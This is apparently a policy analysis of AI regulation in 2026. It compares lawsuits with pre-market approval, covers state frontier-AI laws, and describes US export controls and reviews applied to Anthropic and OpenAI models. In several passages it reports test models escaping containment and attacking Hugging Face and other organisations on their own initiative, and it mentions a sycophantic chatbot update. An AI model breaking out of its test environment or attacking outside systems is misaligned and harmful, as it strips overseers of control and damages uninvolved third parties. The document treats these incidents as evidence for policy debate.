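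A negligence suit looks more promising. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues considered a related case in which researchers testing a model prompt it to write a self-copying program, and the program exploits a flaw in the company's containment, escapes and damages computers elsewhere. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable. But a negligence suit needs an injured party with losses worth suing over, and the people Mythos 5 targeted apparently had few such losses. The Carolina Principles favor oversight by sector regulators, which can tell a bank how to use a model but have no authority over how a developer tests one.

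### Would approval have caught them?

Approval at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so nobody would have submitted it. The other model that OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have needed approval, but a reviewer would have had to run a similar test to measure its hacking ability. AISI, a government tester, also had a test go wrong. An approval agency would run more tests like these and have more accidents unless it contained the models better.

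Approval might have helped with Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic was already offering the model to invited customers for defensive security work, without the safety filters built into the related public model. It misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, often enough for a careful reviewer to notice. The true rate is uncertain because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and because AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks. Still, in some runs the model misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. A reviewer who knew that before release could have demanded more training or tighter limits on access. But AISI had not expected this behaviour, so a standard test with no internet access might have missed it.

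Rules on how to contain and monitor models during testing would have addressed both incidents more directly, without making any release wait for approval. AISI has since decided to watch its tests as they run and to justify internet access each time.

The aftermath also gives Sacks some support. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and it found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. Both companies then announced new precautions. All of this happened without a regulator's veto, but the companies chose to disclose, and they were lucky that the damage was small.

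### When lawsuits work better than rules in advance

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984) gave the standard account of when society should leave a risk to lawsuits and when it should set rules beforehand. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

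These conditions give very different results for a faulty chatbot answer and a catastrophic cyberattack. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Now suppose that criminals use a newly released model to shut down hospitals and power stations across a country, causing $500 billion of damage.

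Lawsuits have an advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each company can choose the precautions that suit it. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. An airline knows more about its fares and its chatbot than any AI regulator would. In the cyberattack case, the developer knows its model best, but the government knows more about hostile hackers and the power grid's weak points. Developers and governments can both be wrong, as OpenAI and AISI were in July.

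Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combines the ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit in one formula. A company that faces only lawsuits will choose the amount of safety spending, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is what the company owns. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y, since a company can't pay more than it owns. The best choice for society minimises x + p(x) × h. The company makes that choice only if victims always sue and it can pay in full.

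Air Canada could afford C$800, but few passengers will go to a tribunal over that sum, so q is low and the airline has too little reason to fix its chatbot. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the standard remedy, which is to raise damages to make up for the cases nobody brings. If one victim in ten sues, that victim should receive ten times the loss. Class actions have a similar effect, and passengers can also switch airlines.

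For the cyberattack, suppose the developer has $50 billion in assets and a 40% chance of being sued successfully. On average, it would pay $20 billion for an attack that caused $500 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $1 billion and makes the attack one percentage point less likely would save society $5 billion on average but save the company only $200 million, so the company would have no financial reason to adopt it. The July incidents suggest that a developer could realistically escape being sued. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed.

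Shavell cites estimates that lawyers and courts cost at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives in a lawsuit. But those costs arise only after harm, while a regulator has to be paid every year. Checking a chatbot's millions of answers in advance would cost far more than settling the occasional dispute. Regulation would cost less than lawsuits for the cyberattack, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, while thousands of victims might sue.

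Shavell's conditions therefore favour lawsuits for most chatbot mistakes and rules set in advance for the catastrophic attack. They do not favour approval over other advance rules. In his model, regulation is a standard of care that a company must meet before it carries on an activity, so a rule about secure testing would also qualify.

He also found that using both methods together is generally best, unless lawsuits are so weak that they add nothing. This bears on Sacks's complaint in September that approval "supersedes product liability". Congress can give approval that effect. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks most state-law suits over its safety, because the device statute overrides conflicting state requirements. A year later it allowed a patient injured by an FDA-approved drug to sue over the drug's warning label. An AI law could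 state that approval is no defence.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to rely mainly on liability. He argues that it deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. But even he doesn't think existing law is enough. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that victims must prove negligence and that courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Weil would hold developers liable even when they had been careful. After smaller accidents, he would use punitive damages to make them pay for the catastrophe that might have happened, which could be far more than the victim lost. That would improve incentives considerably, but it would need new legislation or unusually bold judges.

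Even so, some harms are too large for any lawsuit to compensate. An article in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would be $10 trillion, and the developer would go bankrupt long before paying them in full.

### Disclosure, incident reports and audits in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that go further than relying on lawsuits but stop short of requiring approval. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

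California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, it sets no standards for what the framework must contain beyond this explanation. According to Brookings, a developer must also publish a report on a model's abilities and intended uses before releasing it, and a large developer must include the results of its risk assessments. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" group.

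SB 53 applies to unreleased models in one respect. It requires large developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That would cover a prototype like OpenAI's, although the state would learn only the company's own conclusions.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists deaths or injuries after a model escapes control or someone steals its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get round controls, but not if this happens in a test designed to prompt such deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody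 and began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress has a similar gap because it exempts structured testing from its reporting requirement. Legislators could close these gaps by requiring reports of near misses, which aviation authorities have collected for decades.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and check whether a company is meeting its obligations. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

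None of these laws lets an official stop a release. They consist almost entirely of the transparency rules, disclosures and audits that Sacks said could be considered, so his argument at Chapel Hill gives him little reason to oppose their content. He objects to states making the rules, and wants Congress to replace their differing laws with one national rulebook. A harder case for him is a company that releases a model after an Illinois auditor finds that it has ignored its own safety framework. Under SB 315 the state attorney general can seek a fine, but a company that expects to earn billions from the model may decide to pay it.

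### Should governments wait for actual harm?

Huang would wait longer than Sacks to regulate AI, since he wanted the G20 to regulate only actual harm. In July he had already urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not happened, which he called "science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He suspected that some companies hoped for regulations that would benefit them.

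He has a point, because people have often been wrong about which AI harms would come first. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. A law written that spring might have restricted harmless models for years. Waiting also works well when a company can reverse its mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the update made the chatbot overly flattering.

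Correction by governments tends to be slower. Facebook, one of Sacks's examples, was 15 years old and had more than two billion users when the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The AI Now Institute objects that enforcement often comes long after the harm, when it is too late to repair. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that while a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, too many people depend on it for change to be easy.

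The distinction between theoretical and actual harm also leaves out what tests can show. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has harmed nobody, but it has demonstrated that it can break in. Regulators in other fields act on this kind of evidence. For example, the FAA requires changes to a new type of aircraft if its wing fails on the ground, without waiting for a crash.

Until July 2026, an AI model that attacked strangers on its own initiative was largely a theoretical danger. Under Huang's principle, governments could regulate that danger now that it has happened. The harm was limited because Hugging Face caught the intruder and a volunteer maintainer rejected some suspicious code. Under the same principle, governments could not regulate models that can help design a virus until someone had used one to start an outbreak.

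## Does the United States already run an approval system?

When David Sacks warned the G20 against an "FDA for AI" in September 2026, US officials had spent part of the summer deciding when two American companies could sell their newest models. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering two models to foreigners without a licence, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model. The administration described its review system as voluntary, but critics on the left and the right called it licensing.

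### From Hassett's remark to a signed order

In April Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began looking for a way to vet such models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a possible executive order. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying models that might create vulnerabilities would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". That would be full pre-market approval, with the burden of proof on the developer.

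According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly played down the remark inside the administration. Sacks told Fox Business that the real issue was that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted to strengthen American computer systems rather than restrict American companies.

The draft order was much milder than Hassett's remark. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before launch, and a clause ruled out compulsory licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials still pushed for 14 days instead.

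Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May and had invited executives to watch. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead in AI. Görgen, citing the Washington Post, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks had also told a senior official that he feared voluntary reviews might become mandatory. On the other side, Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency.

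Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Sacks had not got rid of the review, but the order cut it from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies in charge must consult. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the shorter period as a likely compromise and the whole order as a win for those who want AI to advance quickly.

### How the voluntary review works

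*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials but makes the decision.

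A participating developer asks the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early partly so they can strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, before everyone else gets it.

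The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. If a developer gives officials a finished model on 1 March, the partners get it on 31 March. If they then have it to themselves for 13 days, the public gets it on 13 April, after a wait of 43 days. Under the May draft, the same launch could have taken 103 days. If the company finishes a model every two months, the public would be less than one generation behind after 43 days and nearly two behind after 103. The added delay would be shorter if the developer used the time for safety work it had to do anyway.

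If officials still have concerns on day 31, the order gives them no power to extend the review or refuse a release, and the section ends with the disclaimer about licensing and preclearance. The classified benchmark identifies models that need a closer look, but the order does not define when a covered model is safe enough to release.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has separate agreements with developers, which the order does not mention. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Görgen reports that CAISI had nominally carried out 40 pre-release evaluations, and that it deleted the details of the new agreements from its website within days. Testing under these agreements is voluntary, and CAISI can't block a model's release whatever it finds.

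Görgen mainly objects that the spy agencies were taking over model testing. They and the Commerce Department had been competing for control of it, and the May draft gave the classified evaluations to the NSA. The FDA makes rules after public comment and has to defend its decisions in court, whereas the NSA keeps most of its work secret. Officials have good reasons not to publish a test that shows exactly how a model breaks into networks, but a secret test can do little to reassure the public, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to rival companies.

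### How Anthropic lost two models for 18 days

The Commerce Department used a different power ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. The letter, signed by Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

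Another American company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this mattered much. The company said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them too. The US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the letter didn't give enough detail for anyone to check the company's account.

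The legal basis was also unusual. The letter cited a 2018 law on exports of sensitive technology and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military-intelligence agencies. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought it had none. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner.

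Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the official reason, a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, among other commitments. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a vague term. Londoño, at the Cato Institute, writes that Fable returned with tighter safeguards and passed more requests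 to weaker models.

### How OpenAI got its "green light"

In OpenAI's case, the government intervened before the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, Cairncross's and Michael Kratsios's, had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model.

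OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It knew it might have to stagger the release, but it didn't expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI said in its announcement on 26 June that it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

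The administration gave what Axios called a "green light" on 7 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the limited launch. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told CNBC that he had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent.

Altman was still cooperating with government review in September. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he confirmed, in an interview at Chapel Hill the day after Sacks's speech, that the administration had reviewed Astra, the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking ability. He noted that the review was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it."

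He may have meant that any responsible company would submit such a model, or that no company could sensibly refuse. His other remarks suggest the first, since he called the review productive and said that working closely with government testers in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. But a source familiar with the discussions had told Axios in August that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

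### A framework that companies may not copy

By 1 August, the order's deadline, officials had finished the framework meant to replace these improvised arrangements. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Axios, the White House then presented the final version to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to work largely from memory.

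Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives a partial account of the framework from people who attended the briefings. A covered model must be closed, have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. Various officials review the models, rather than a single office. They must keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and record who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to what people will use.

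The final version had no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models, although OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. Fortune found that smaller laboratories and the public did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued the administration on 1 September, the day Sacks spoke. The suit sought the framework's text and legal basis and the names of the companies involved, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

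### Is this pre-market approval?

The order, the letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI differ enough that a single label would be misleading. The table compares them with the approval of a new drug.

| | New drug | June order and August framework | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to wait | Yes | No | Yes, for foreign users, but only after release | No |
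| Power to block | Yes | None in the order | Yes, by requiring an export licence | None stated; OpenAI complied |
| Known standard | Benefits must outweigh risks for the stated use | Secret threshold for coverage; no known standard for release | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; no technical test | None published |
| Time limit | 180 days, but the drug waits if the FDA is late | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None | None; the limits lasted 13 days |
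| Appeal | Hearing, then a federal court | None in the order | A lawsuit, on narrow grounds | None |

The United States does not have pre-market approval in the sense used for drugs, because no general rule requires American developers to wait for official permission. A company that skipped the review would not break any law.

The letter to Anthropic did create a legal duty, but it worked more like a product recall, because Fable 5 was already on sale. After it took effect, Anthropic needed official permission to offer the two models to foreigners again. For those 18 days, the government was deciding whether particular products could be on the market, and it had not told the company in advance what standard the products had to meet.

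GPT-5.6 is the closest case to approval before release. OpenAI had planned to give everyone access at once, but it waited until officials were satisfied. No law required the delay, but OpenAI's executives must have known that the government had shown two weeks earlier that it could force a rival's models off the market within hours.

However, the letter may not be why OpenAI cooperated. Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI might have accepted the limits without any threat, especially if it expected to need the government's goodwill later.

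Either company would have found it difficult to appeal. OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge, and the order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Anthropic could in theory have sued, but the 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for court review of agencies, so a challenger mainly has to show that the department exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did sue, arguing in part that the law did not authorise the letter.

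### The argument over "licensing in practice"

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the most detailed case that the review is voluntary in name only. Adam Conner, who wrote it for the left-leaning think tank, accepts that no single step creates a licensing system but argues that the steps together do, because officials now decide which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. In his view, the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every company with a frontier model. He also worries that a president could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other.

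Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare. It was still unclear then which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

Writers far from Conner's politics reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Londoño considers it worse in some ways than an FDA for AI and argues that companies that avoid the review will probably face retaliation. Anthropic let the government test Fable before launch and lost the model anyway, which suggests that taking part does not protect a company but is poor evidence that avoiding the review leads to retaliation.

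One argument against calling it licensing is that the order twice describes the arrangements with industry as voluntary. Tech Policy Press notes that both the May draft and the final version explicitly rule out a compulsory scheme. OpenAI also said it limited its own launch at the government's request. Sacks's speech implies that he doesn't see the system as licensing either, since he would hardly have warned other countries against approval if he thought Washington already required it. But in May he feared that voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

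An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would have quickly stopped it from trying. This is a good reason to doubt that a standing approval rule could last, but it is less reassuring about single cases. Anthropic disagreed with the letter but obeyed it the same day, and the department withdrew the controls after 18 days. Few lawsuits finish that quickly, so officials can hold back a model for its most commercially valuable weeks on a legal theory that might eventually fail.

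The critics are right that officials controlled the release of particular models in June and early July. It is harder to tell whether they still do. Astra went through the finished framework's review, and Axios did not report any limits on its launch. If a company released a covered model over the reviewers' objection and faced no consequences, the claim that the framework is voluntary would be much more convincing, but if the Commerce Department responded with another letter, the framework would be an approval system for any company whose model crossed the secret threshold.

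### The plan for an industry-run regulator

Some officials wanted to replace the improvised system with a permanent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund and must obey. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Lawfare reports that it published an article proposing a version for AI in April 2026, that Google adopted the idea in June, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued for it in July.

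Claims Journal (2026) describes Hassabis's plan, in which a board of independent technical experts would review models. AI companies would pay for the staff and computing power, and the body would work with government laboratories to develop tests for cyber and biological dangers. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year.

Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for a similar regulator under the SEC, and Wiles was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The plan followed complaints from Silicon Valley about the ad hoc interventions in June. The report left unclear what tests the regulator would run and who would pay for it.

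Fortune reported in July that Sacks thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Six weeks later at Chapel Hill, he opposed any new regulatory body, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view unless he was thinking only of government agencies. An industry-run body could create just as long a queue as a government one if developers had to pass its tests before release. It might hire good testers more easily, because it could pay them more. But the largest companies would provide most of its money and expertise, which makes the regulatory capture Sacks complains of more likely.

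The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the Constitution generally bars Congress from giving a private body power over unwilling companies unless public officials supervise that body closely. But more supervision brings more of the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Officials circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort lost momentum. The plan had apparently gone no further by early December.

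### What the summer did to the Chapel Hill argument

The US position in September was inconsistent with the administration's actions in June. Less than three months before hosting the Chapel Hill meeting, Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic and reportedly wanted GPT-5.6 approved before its release. Sacks was less inconsistent, since he was an outside adviser who had argued against even the voluntary order. A government can also make a sound argument without following it, so the events of the summer matter more as evidence about Sacks's premises than as evidence of inconsistency.

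OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days after a month of previews, which counts against the claim that approval takes years. That timeline is close to the short review some supporters of approval have in mind. But only a few models were involved, and cabinet secretaries personally negotiated the release of GPT-5.6, which they could not do for every developer. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how fast a permanent agency would be.

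In the Anthropic case, officials had to stretch an existing law to make it fit, as Mayer Brown shows. They treated the use of a chatbot as an export and applied a rule about foreign spies to the whole world. They did act under existing law after the product was on sale, as Sacks recommends, but they would not have needed to stretch that law if it had dealt well with a model that can attack networks. With GPT-5.6, they acted on what the model could do, without waiting for harm.

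Opponents of approval can find support in the same events. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had called the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused some military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the export controls were part of that dispute rather than a response to real danger, which is the kind of abuse Londoño expects from any official with a veto. No published evidence settles the matter, and the report of weak safeguards gives the government an innocent explanation. But without a written standard, neither a company nor the government can easily show whether the motives were political.

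A law on approval need not be as arbitrary. The officials who stopped Fable 5 had no pass mark to apply, no duty to publish reasons and no deadline, and a statute could set all three. People disagree about how much control there should be, but few of them defend control that is secret and improvised. Anthropic said on the day it lost its models that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law. Conner wants temporary powers with court review, and even Londoño wants Congress to step in.

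The administration's best defence is that governments should leave nearly all AI alone but make an exception to examine the few models, like Mythos, that could seriously damage a country's networks. Even Sacks had conceded in June that Mythos was dangerous. This defence is reasonable but much narrower than the warning the ministers heard, and it resembles Just Security's proposal for a compulsory cyber review. Other countries could claim the same exception. They also have a grievance because the American letter of 12 June barred their citizens from using Fable 5 without giving their governments a say.
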